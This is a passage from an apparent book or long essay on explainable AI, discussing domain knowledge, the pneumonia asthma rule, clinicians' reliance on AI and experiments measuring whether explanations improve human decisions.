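People may be able to learn new concepts from a model that uses patterns they have no concept for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in its activations that consistently distinguished the two. They kept directions that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also required each concept to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the program could learn from example positions to choose better moves in new positions involving the same concept.

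Four leading grandmasters took part in the human experiment. They first chose moves in a set of example positions, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers counted the grandmasters' correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
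| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, even though nobody named or defined the concepts for them. The study also directly tested understanding as correct inference, because the players had to find AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen. But each player saw only 36 to 48 positions in total, so one extra correct answer raised a score by at least six percentage points. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the final positions may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect unusual moves. Because the study required concepts to be teachable, its results also cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

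A bank could try the same method with a feature like f17. Loan officers would study pairs of applicants with high and low values, then guess which of two new applicants had the higher value. If they succeeded, they would have begun to learn the missing concept, and might eventually agree on a name for it. Examples alone would not teach people the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs, because people can't see those patterns.

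## What field studies show about missing domain knowledge

Even when every feature has a familiar name, a reader may not know whether a rule makes sense. When f17 is broken down into its components, the bank's formula adds 0.08 points for each direct debit an applicant has. The refused applicant knows what a direct debit is and can do the sum, but she can't tell why people with more of them did better in the bank's past data.

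Perhaps direct debits prevent missed payments because the money leaves the account automatically, in which case the bank should encourage borrowers to use them. Or perhaps they have no effect but are more common among people with steady incomes, so the rule works only until applicants learn about it. The pattern could also be an artefact of the data. If the bank cancels borrowers' direct debits when they default, and counted the direct debits in its training data afterwards, past defaulters would seem to have had few all along. The rule would then be of little use for new applicants, who haven't defaulted.

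All three explanations fit the same weight, so neither the formula nor a feature attribution can show which is correct. Someone who has worked in the bank's collections department might recognise the artefact at once. Researchers learn about this barrier mainly from case histories, interviews and workplace observation, because professionals pick up much of their domain knowledge on the job and outsiders wouldn't know to test for it.

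### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a project begun in the mid-1990s to test whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients. A neural network was the most accurate model. Another program produced if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

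Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing, so they tend to seek help early. Hospitals then treated them as high-risk patients and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

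The rule was therefore true of the records but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. The records showed deaths after treatment, whereas a hospital making that decision needs to know what would happen without treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had made their risk look low.

A reader without medical knowledge would have inferred from the rule that asthmatics could safely recover at home. She might have thought of a reason, such as that asthma medicine protects the lungs. Caruana says that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule. Many people would find it odd, but they could just as easily have suspected a programming error. To find the real reason, they would have needed to know how hospitals handle asthmatics, which is knowledge of hospital routine as much as of the disease.

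The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what else the network had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead, although it was considerably less accurate on one dataset. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the one who died as riskier 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

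Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, with 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, the kind whose charts Kaur's data scientists had to read, and added ten interactions between pairs of features. On the measure just described, the model scored 85.7 per cent, against 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. Its chart for asthma showed the familiar drop in risk. The charts for chest pain and chronic lung disease showed similar drops, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the cause, but said this needed further investigation.

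Because the model adds up a separate score for each feature, an expert can edit one without retraining the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asthmatic woman's other features give her a total of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of dying, and that the model subtracts 0.3 for asthma. Her estimated risk falls to 7.6 per cent. If the hospital admits only patients above 9 per cent, it sends her home. Deleting the asthma score returns the estimate to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 raises the estimate to 13 per cent, so the hospital would admit her after either edit.

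Caruana and colleagues describe both repairs, but the data can't be used to determine which is better. The records contain too few untreated asthmatics to measure how dangerous pneumonia would be for them, so the +0.3 would rest on a doctor's judgement. Either repair could also make the model look less accurate on these records, because the asthmatics in them did survive more often. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' future care should keep the asthma rule, because the insurer needs to predict who will survive under current treatment.

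### Rules that nobody can judge by intuition

The doctors could explain the asthma rule because they already knew the missing fact. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had linked the risk of death to skin cancer instead. Even a specialist would have had no obvious explanation for that link, but no good reason to dismiss it either.

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if it is too complex for a person to work out in her head how inputs become outputs. They call a rule nonintuitive if she can state it exactly but can't reason about why it holds, as with Felten's sock colours. A counterintuitive rule, such as the one about asthma, contradicts what people expect, whereas people have no expectations about the subject of a nonintuitive rule.

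A shorter rule list can make a model less inscrutable by showing people its rules. It doesn't explain why those are the rules, and people tend to supply reasons from intuition without noticing. Requiring every rule to describe a cause wouldn't solve this, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as the correlations.

Some legal scholars would restrict rules that nobody can make sense of. Selbst and Barocas discuss Pauline Kim's example of a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Kim would make a rule based on this pattern illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could find a sensible reason for it. Computer scientists, by contrast, tend to keep a strange rule unless it is obviously wrong. Both approaches mean deciding in advance how to treat strange rules, without finding out whether a particular one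 is sound.

Intuition is also unreliable for judging rules that developers value because people would not have thought of them. It can lead people to reject a real discovery or accept a false one that fits what they already believe. Selbst and Barocas report that while writing about the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and either version would have sounded convincing.

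Professional experience doesn't fix this. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians what they had learned from a test in which patients draw a person. Many said that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had not supported this. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired with symptoms at random, and the students reported the same link. The clinicians' years of practice had apparently strengthened a guess that any layperson might make.

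Still, intuition draws on far more information than any training set. The asthma rule would have passed every accuracy test on the hospitals' records, and only people who knew something missing from those records could object to it. Intuition is therefore still worth consulting, although the evidence against it is a reason not to treat it as final.

Selbst and Barocas recommend documenting how developers made a model, so that people don't have to rely on intuition alone to understand it. For a credit model, the documentation would explain whether the developers tried to predict default or profit, how they collected the data, and what limits of cost or staff they faced. It would also cover how the lender uses the result. One lender might refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 per cent, while another might have a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent.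 Organisations could publish the documentation or keep it for a court or regulator.

Such a record could have exposed the artefact in the bank's data, because it would give the date on which the bank counted the direct debits. But a reader would understand why that date matters only if she knew that the bank cancels direct debits after a default. A record also wouldn't explain why skin cancer predicts death from pneumonia, though it can show that developers were careful in adopting such a strange rule, which may be enough to justify the rule for some purposes.

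### What professionals know that models don't

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The interviewees described working with people who can find a model's faults, whom the researchers call "model breakers". These include domain experts who may know little about machine learning.

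These experts contributed at several stages. Before building a model, one data scientist in finance reviewed lists of possible variables with the client's staff and asked what they thought drove the outcome. A doctor who worked on a model of hospital deaths looked beyond its overall accuracy for "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient. Another interviewee found that a list of the ten most important features was of little use to doctors, who always checked five things and wanted information they could act on.

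Domain experts also made mistakes. One consultant used the word "superstition" for his clients' false beliefs about their own business, though he thought most of their expectations were correct. Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals and heard mostly from the technical side, so the clients might have described the same disagreements differently.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied radiologists at work in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain of their own diagnoses. Only one department consistently used the results in its final judgements. Its radiologists had developed ways of questioning a result and comparing it with their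 own knowledge, which took extra time. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians consider an AI system's recommendations for treating sepsis. Some accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another.

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Kawakami and colleagues, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), found that these workers relied on details of the call and the family's circumstances that the score did not reflect. The workers also knew that the score predicted what might happen over the next two years, while they had to judge whether a child was in danger now. An explanation listing the score's main features would have included neither those details nor the difference in time frame. Like the screener in the Sibyl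 study who doubted that missing birth dates could protect a child, these workers knew what the records meant in practice.

*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports a study of scientists working with software developers. The earlier research suggests that many experts find explanations frustrating and don't engage with them. It also describes a growing gap between newcomers, who know about AI but have little experience of the field, and veterans, who know the field but little about AI. Neither group can fully judge a model without the other's help.

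A small field study can uncover knowledge that nobody would have thought to include in an experiment. It can't show how often such knowledge is missing elsewhere, since another hospital may have different tools and routines. Without a comparison group, researchers also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of seniority or time pressure. And they often don't learn whether the expert was right. They may see a radiologist overrule a model for a plausible reason but not find out whether the patient had cancer.

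A technical fault caused Allegheny County's child-welfare tool to show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had some ability to recognise bad scores in real cases, though we can't tell from the study exactly which knowledge they used.

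### Experts and novices with the same advice

Experiments can compare people with different amounts of domain knowledge more directly. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) gave members of the public explanations in two tasks. One was predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which most people have some ideas about. The other was predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, which few people have ideas about. The researchers judged the explanations by whether they improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice its uncertainty, and led them to trust it only when they should. In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. The tasks also differed in other ways, so domain knowledge may not account for the whole difference in results.

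People with less domain knowledge can gain more from an explanation when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave doctors correct diagnoses, with or without marks on the X-ray showing the relevant area. The marks helped doctors from other specialties considerably more than they helped radiologists. The experiment didn't test whether either group would notice incorrect advice.

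In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system and had no explanation. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the moderately experienced and 20 per cent for the inexperienced.

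*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, suggests that even people with medical knowledge can miss a model's errors when they are shown explanations. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw pictures highlighting the areas that had influenced the model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which a clinician should have been able to recognise. The experiment couldn't show whether participants invented a reason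 for the highlighting or simply paid little attention to it.

### A formal model of failed explanations

An expert may also have the right knowledge, but nobody finds how it connects to the machine-learning model. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* models this problem mathematically. An explainer knows *N* concepts, including the one she has to explain, and shares *K* of the others with her listener. At each attempt, she picks a concept and checks whether the listener knows it. If he does, the explanation succeeds, because the main version of the mathematical model assumes that all the explainer's concepts are connected and that the listener will accept any chain of connections. Both people are honest, want to succeed and communicate perfectly.

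If they share no concepts, every attempt fails, so shared knowledge is necessary. If they share some, the average number of attempts is:

Expected attempts = *N* / (*K* + 1)

With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, the explainer needs about 27 attempts on average. If they share 29, she needs 10.

Each attempt takes time, and neither person knows how many concepts they share. Suppose they start by considering every possible number equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. The chance falls to 1 in 3 after one failure, 1 in 4 after two, and so on, because each failure suggests that they share less than they thought. If success is worth the time of ten attempts, it makes sense to stop after nine failures, when the chance is 1 in 11. If they share 10 concepts out of 300, the first nine attempts all fail about 73 per cent of the time. The two people then give up even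 though a connection exists, so shared knowledge isn't sufficient when time is limited. People who start out confident that they share a lot will rationally persist for longer.

The paper concludes that people may always need to trust complex AI systems they can't understand. The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that honest and well-informed people will sometimes give up too early. In the example, the explainer would certainly succeed within 290 attempts, so she fails only if she decides to stop. She also can't ask the listener what he knows. A real adviser could ask a loan officer whether she has worked with farmers, and skip most of the unsuccessful attempts.

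In the paper's model, explainers who know more take longer to find a connection, but only if the shared knowledge stays the same. An explainer with 3,000 concepts, 100 of them shared, would need about 30 attempts on average, hardly more than before. However, real knowledge is less connected than the model assumes, and real listeners reject long chains of reasoning, so explanation may be harder in practice.

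When explanation fails, a person can trust the system's advice, reject it, or test the system on cases whose outcome she knows. The paper recommends that developers build records of reliability that others can verify, which would give people a reason for trust that they can check.

### Ways to supply the missing knowledge

The easiest remedy is to include the background with the explanation. A note that hospitals usually sent asthmatics to intensive care would have warned any reader of the pneumonia model. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) illustrates the value of background with a scatter of plus and minus signs that looks almost random until someone draws the coastlines of a world map around them, showing that the plus signs are port cities. But the writer of a note has to know which fact is missing, and the developers of the pneumonia model did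 not. Developers can also overlook how much knowledge they assume, as some did in the retinopathy experiment.

Experts can also change the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets people redraw the curves of a generalised additive model on screen and see how the predictions change. Seven data scientists found it easy to use, and doctors had begun to use it on models for pneumonia and sepsis, but this doesn't show that the doctors' edits made patients safer.

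Developers can build experts' expectations into a model instead of correcting it once it is finished. One of Hong's interviewees guaranteed her users that a higher exam score would never count against an applicant. A bank could similarly require that an extra missed payment never raises a credit score. If such a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, the developers know that either the data or the expert's belief needs investigation.

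Expert knowledge doesn't always improve predictions. In the pneumonia study, doctors had divided patients' ages and other measurements into medically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues used these ranges instead of curves learned from the data, the model's score fell by about one percentage point. Srinivasan and colleagues report better results in drug design, where researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 human-chosen chemical definitions. One kind improved on 71 of 73 datasets and the other on 63. Accuracy is a fair test in drug design, where the measurements don't depend on how doctors treated anyone, but a bad one for the asthma edit, which deliberately departs from the records.

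Teaching the field to everyone who reads a model is rarely practical. A loan officer might learn about harvest incomes in an afternoon, but a statistician can't gain years of lending experience from a course, and an applicant shouldn't have to. It is more realistic for developers and experts to work together, which is how the pneumonia team discovered what was wrong. The experts had the necessary information, so a better explanation written by the developers alone would not have helped. Srinvasan and colleagues therefore argue for repeated exchanges in which experts can correct the model as well as question it.

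Simkute also recommends ongoing collaboration, but this takes up experts' time. Some of Hong's interviewees had trouble arranging meetings, and others found it hard to tell what their colleagues didn't know. Neither study compared models built with experts to models built without them, so the evidence for pairing is mostly participants' reports and individual successes such as the asthma case.

### When the knowledge does not exist yet

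None of these remedies works if no expert has the answer. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson presented a program that played the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook from a table covering every possible position. Srinivasan and colleagues retell Donald Michie's account of international masters playing against it with the queen, the side that should win. The program defended with moves that seemed bizarre to them, such as separating its king from its rook, and they repeatedly failed to beat it. When they asked why it made these moves, the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

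Thompson had at least worked through every position, so he could be sure that the moves were right. Doctors can't work through every possible patient. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues found that a neural network could tell men from women by photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs revealed a person's sex. The finding held for patients whose photographs the researchers had not used in training, so it was unlikely to be a coincidence, but specialists still had to work out what the network was responding to.

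Testing a strange rule on new patients doesn't always show whether it is safe to act on. The asthma rule would probably have held in any hospital that gave asthmatics the same care, so a second hospital's records could have made it look more reliable. To find out whether such a rule is safe, researchers need patients who received different treatment, or an experiment that changes the treatment, but they couldn't ethically send asthmatics home to see how many died. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk of death, a hospital could have used the pattern to forecast deaths under its existing treatment, but left it out of admission decisions until someone had worked out why it occurred.

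## Whether explanations, simpler models or training improve decisions

A loan officer who uses a model may misread its weights, have no time to follow its 300 features, and not know what one of them means. Her bank mainly wants to know whether removing any of these barriers would improve her decisions. Researchers test this by giving people a model's predictions, with or without help in understanding them, and counting how many of their decisions are correct.

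### The usual experiment

Most of these experiments compare scores for up to four conditions: people alone, the model alone, people who see the model's predictions, and people who see the predictions with explanations. The effect of the explanations is the difference between the last two scores.

A test might use 100 old loan applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The officer alone judges 70 correctly, and the model alone judges 80 correctly. Both are right on 60 applications and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right 20 times and the officer 10 times. When the officer sees the model's predictions, she keeps her answer if the model agrees, and otherwise has to choose between the two answers.

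| | Follows the model when it alone is right | Follows the model when she alone is right | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | | | 70 |
| Model alone | | | 80 |
| Officer with predictions | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 |
| Officer with predictions and explanations | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 60 + 18 + 0 = 78 |

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. In this example, the explanations lead the officer to accept two more correct predictions and two more wrong ones, so her score stays the same. If she always chose correctly between the two answers, she would score 90.

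Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition does not separate following a model too often from following it in the wrong cases. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the model. When the officer sees only predictions, she follows the model in 24 of 30 disagreements. Someone who always knew which answer was right would follow it in 20 and score 90. A person who followed it 24 times but chose the cases as well as possible would score 86. The officer scores 12 points below 90, losing 4 by following the model too often and 8 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her the model's error rate might recover the 4 points, but to recover the 8 she needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong.

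### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a statistically significant difference.

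Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments with the same design in which people did different tasks with a model that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People identifying birds improved from 81 per cent alone to 90 per cent with the model. People looking for fake hotel reviews improved from 55 to 69 per cent, but would have done better by copying the model every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

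Their test of explanations compared experiments that also differed in other ways, so it could have missed a small benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tested this more directly with experiments in which separate groups made the same kind of decision with and without explanations. Across 7,706 participants, people given explanations as well as predictions scored 0.09 higher on a similar scale than people given predictions alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores typically vary by ten percentage points, this gain is less than one extra correct decision in a hundred.

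Even this may be an overestimate. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and could have been due to chance, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant. The best current estimate is therefore that these explanations add little or nothing to the average accuracy of people who already have a model's prediction. Haag's analysis covers only the accuracy of classifications, so it doesn't show whether an explanation helps a refused applicant find an error in her file.

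Earlier studies seemed more encouraging because people with explanations did better than people alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually far better than the participants. In one study, people detected 51 per cent of deceptive reviews alone and 75 per cent with help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would have raised their scores.

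Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People using the AI outscored both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve scores significantly over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, as in the loan officer's case. Also explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure did no better overall. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions and found that participants followed the AI slightly too often, but lost most of their points by following it on the wrong questions.

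Explanations written by language models seem to have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when they came with explanations. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation was inconsistent. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with search results, and about as accurately, but relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

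### How much an explanation could add

A result close to zero could mean that the explanation was poor or that decisions had no room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows how to calculate the most an explanation could help, using an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how the information she has relates to the outcome. An explanation is calculated from the model's inputs and prediction, so it gives her no new information if she already has the inputs. It can help real people only by helping them make better use of the information they have. The ideal decision maker's score is therefore an upper limit on what anyone can achieve with the explanation.

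Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in the loan test repaid. Someone who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 60 times. Of the 50 applicants whose files show clean records, 45 repaid, and of the 50 whose files show missed payments, 15 did. If the files contain nothing else useful, the best policy is to approve only applicants with clean records. This gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions, 20 more than without the files. Loan officers who see the files and the predictions already make 78 correct decisions, so an explanation can add at most 2.

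This ceiling is below the 90 that a perfect choice between the officer and the model would achieve, because the files may not show which of them is right. But officers may know things that aren't in the files, such as which applicants are farmers waiting for the harvest. Guo, Ustun and Hullman test for this by checking whether the ideal decision maker does better with the files and people's own decisions than with the files alone. If so, the ceiling is higher, and in this example it could be as high as 90. An explanation that gained one point would achieve half of the possible improvement under the lower ceiling, but only a twelfth if the ceiling were 90.

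The ceiling depends on how the bank scores decisions. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, it should give defaults five times the weight, and the ceiling will change. Researchers also have to sort complicated inputs such as X-rays into groups of similar cases, because no two are identical, and the ceiling can depend on how they group them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to Bansal's review tasks and found that the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. A pilot study without explanations could have shown this in advance. In an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people were poor judges without help. Compared with showing the prediction alone, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random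 words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so the benefit probably came largely from making people more willing to follow a model that was better than they were.

An explanation can also contain useful information that its reader fails to use. The same paper describes an audit that used labelled features from a sparse autoencoder to tell whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor would need. The actual auditor, a language model standing in for a person, improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 points with five.

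### When people check what they are told

People may decide that checking an explanation isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five experiments and 731 participants. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. The difficulty of the explanation and the payment for correct answers also affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

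Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because anyone can trace a suggested path and see whether it runs into a wall. An attribution that takes 1.0 point off for missed payments does not let people check in this way whether the applicant will repay. The experiments therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they probably do not show that explanations would do so for most loan decisions or diagnoses.

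Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A bank that chose its software based on loan officers' preferences might therefore reject the most effective version.

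Feedback is another way to learn when to trust a model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

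None of those papers randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) did so in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, and found that feedback increased trust more reliably than interpretability did, but that both had only modest effects on performance. Feedback is hard to provide in lending, where defaults may take years and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

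Direct evidence for simpler models is mixed. In the flat-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a small model's weights helped people predict its output but did not help them estimate prices. In *"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?"* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan gave people tutorials on the patterns a model had found in fake hotel reviews. The tutorials improved people's judgements, with or without the model's help during the test. Tutorials and explanations based on simple models were more useful than those based on a more accurate deep network. A simpler model may therefore be more useful for teaching people about a task than for advising them on each case.

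### Two accounts of the weak effects

One interpretation of these results is that explanations do little for decisions, perhaps because people treat them as a reason to accept a prediction or can judge the case just as well without them. The other is that explanations can help, but most experiments addressed a different barrier from the one holding people back. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research that similarly attributes failures to users' limited knowledge of AI, to overly complex or misleading explanations, or to both.

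Attributions mainly address complexity. They don't help someone who misreads the numbers or can't tell that a highlighted feature is irrelevant. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, distinguish tasks in which a model imitates a human skill, such as judging the tone of a review, from tasks in which it discovers patterns that people don't know. Lai and colleagues suspect that people need training before they can use explanations of unfamiliar patterns.

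Haag's average is compatible with this account, but also with a uniform benefit. The average improvement would be 0.09 if a quarter of participants faced the barrier that an explanation removes and it raised their scores by 0.36, or if it raised everyone's scores by 0.09. Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment is better evidence, because marks on the images helped radiologists least. But all the advice was correct, so the marks may have helped the other doctors only by making them more likely to accept it.

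The wrong-remedy account is also hard to refute, because after any failed experiment its defenders can name another barrier. To test it fairly, researchers would have to identify each participant's barrier before measuring the decisions. They could recruit loan officers who misread the weights of a logistic regression, and statisticians who don't know about farmers' seasonal incomes. A random third of each group would get a lesson on reading weights, another third a note about seasonal incomes, and the rest neither. Everyone would then have access to the model and its predictions while judging the same applications, many of them from farmers.

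If the wrong-remedy account is right, the lesson should help the loan officers more and the note should help the statisticians more. If neither remedy improves the decisions of the group that needs it, even though a test shows that people understood it and there was room to improve, then something other than a lack of understanding limited their decisions. None of the experiments described here matches remedies to barriers in this way. Until one does, a bank has no good reason to expect that adding attributions to its officers' screens will by itself improve lending decisions.

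### Finding the barrier

To find out which barrier people face outside an experiment, Mann and colleagues suggest asking first whether someone is concealing the system on purpose, and then whether the relevant experts also find it opaque. If the experts understand it, lay people probably lack skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the likely causes include complexity, foreign representation and dependence on other specialists. Mann and colleagues present this as a sketch that practitioners still have to refine and test.

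Before using it, one has to decide who needs to infer what. According to Zhou and Danks, test queries can tell people affected by a decision which inputs made a difference, even if the model is a deep network, while its users can often find what they need in design documents. Once the purpose is clear, the procedure can be extended to all five barriers:

1. Does someone have the necessary information but refuse to share it? If so, the barrier is secrecy.
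2. If not, can a statistician and an experienced lender draw the inference together? If they can, the audience lacks knowledge that one or both of them have. If the statistician's explanation is enough to help the audience, the barrier is technical illiteracy. If the lender's is enough, it is missing domain knowledge.
3. If the two experts fail, can they say what each of the model's quantities means? If not, the barrier is semantic mapping.
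4. If they know what every quantity means but can't work out the combined effect, the barrier is complexity. They can check this by trying a smaller version of the model.

If none of these answers fits, the cause may be lost knowledge, or a fact about the world that nobody has discovered yet.

For the pneumonia model, the procedure leads to the second question. The computer scientists could read the asthma rule but needed the doctors to explain it, so a lesson in machine learning would not have helped. For COMPAS, outsiders have to stop at the first question, because they can't tell how hard the formula is to understand until they see it. If it were disclosed, they would have to start again, because they could face another barrier.

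### When removing one barrier raises another

Removing one barrier sometimes only reveals another, and sometimes the remedy itself creates a problem. A bank required to disclose its model might hand over 44,850 interaction weights, the source code and years of test results. Mann and colleagues point out that even simple information can be hard to find among large amounts of other material, and that burying it on purpose is a form of concealment. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision may be no better off.

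Reducing complexity can make semantic mapping harder. If developers combine 300 features into twelve weighted sums, the model has fewer parts, but each may be as hard to interpret as f17. Splitting f17 into its three familiar components makes it easier to interpret but gives the model more parts. The added complexity is worth accepting for one feature, but may not be if developers have to split a hundred.

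If applicants can read a bank's model, they may also be able to manipulate it, which gives the bank a reason to make it secret again. Background facts can supply missing domain knowledge, but they also make an explanation longer, and the clinicians consulted in the retinopathy study already thought the patient handouts contained too much. Technical training can make people too confident in an explanation, as it may have done for the AI students who trusted a robot's unlabelled numbers.

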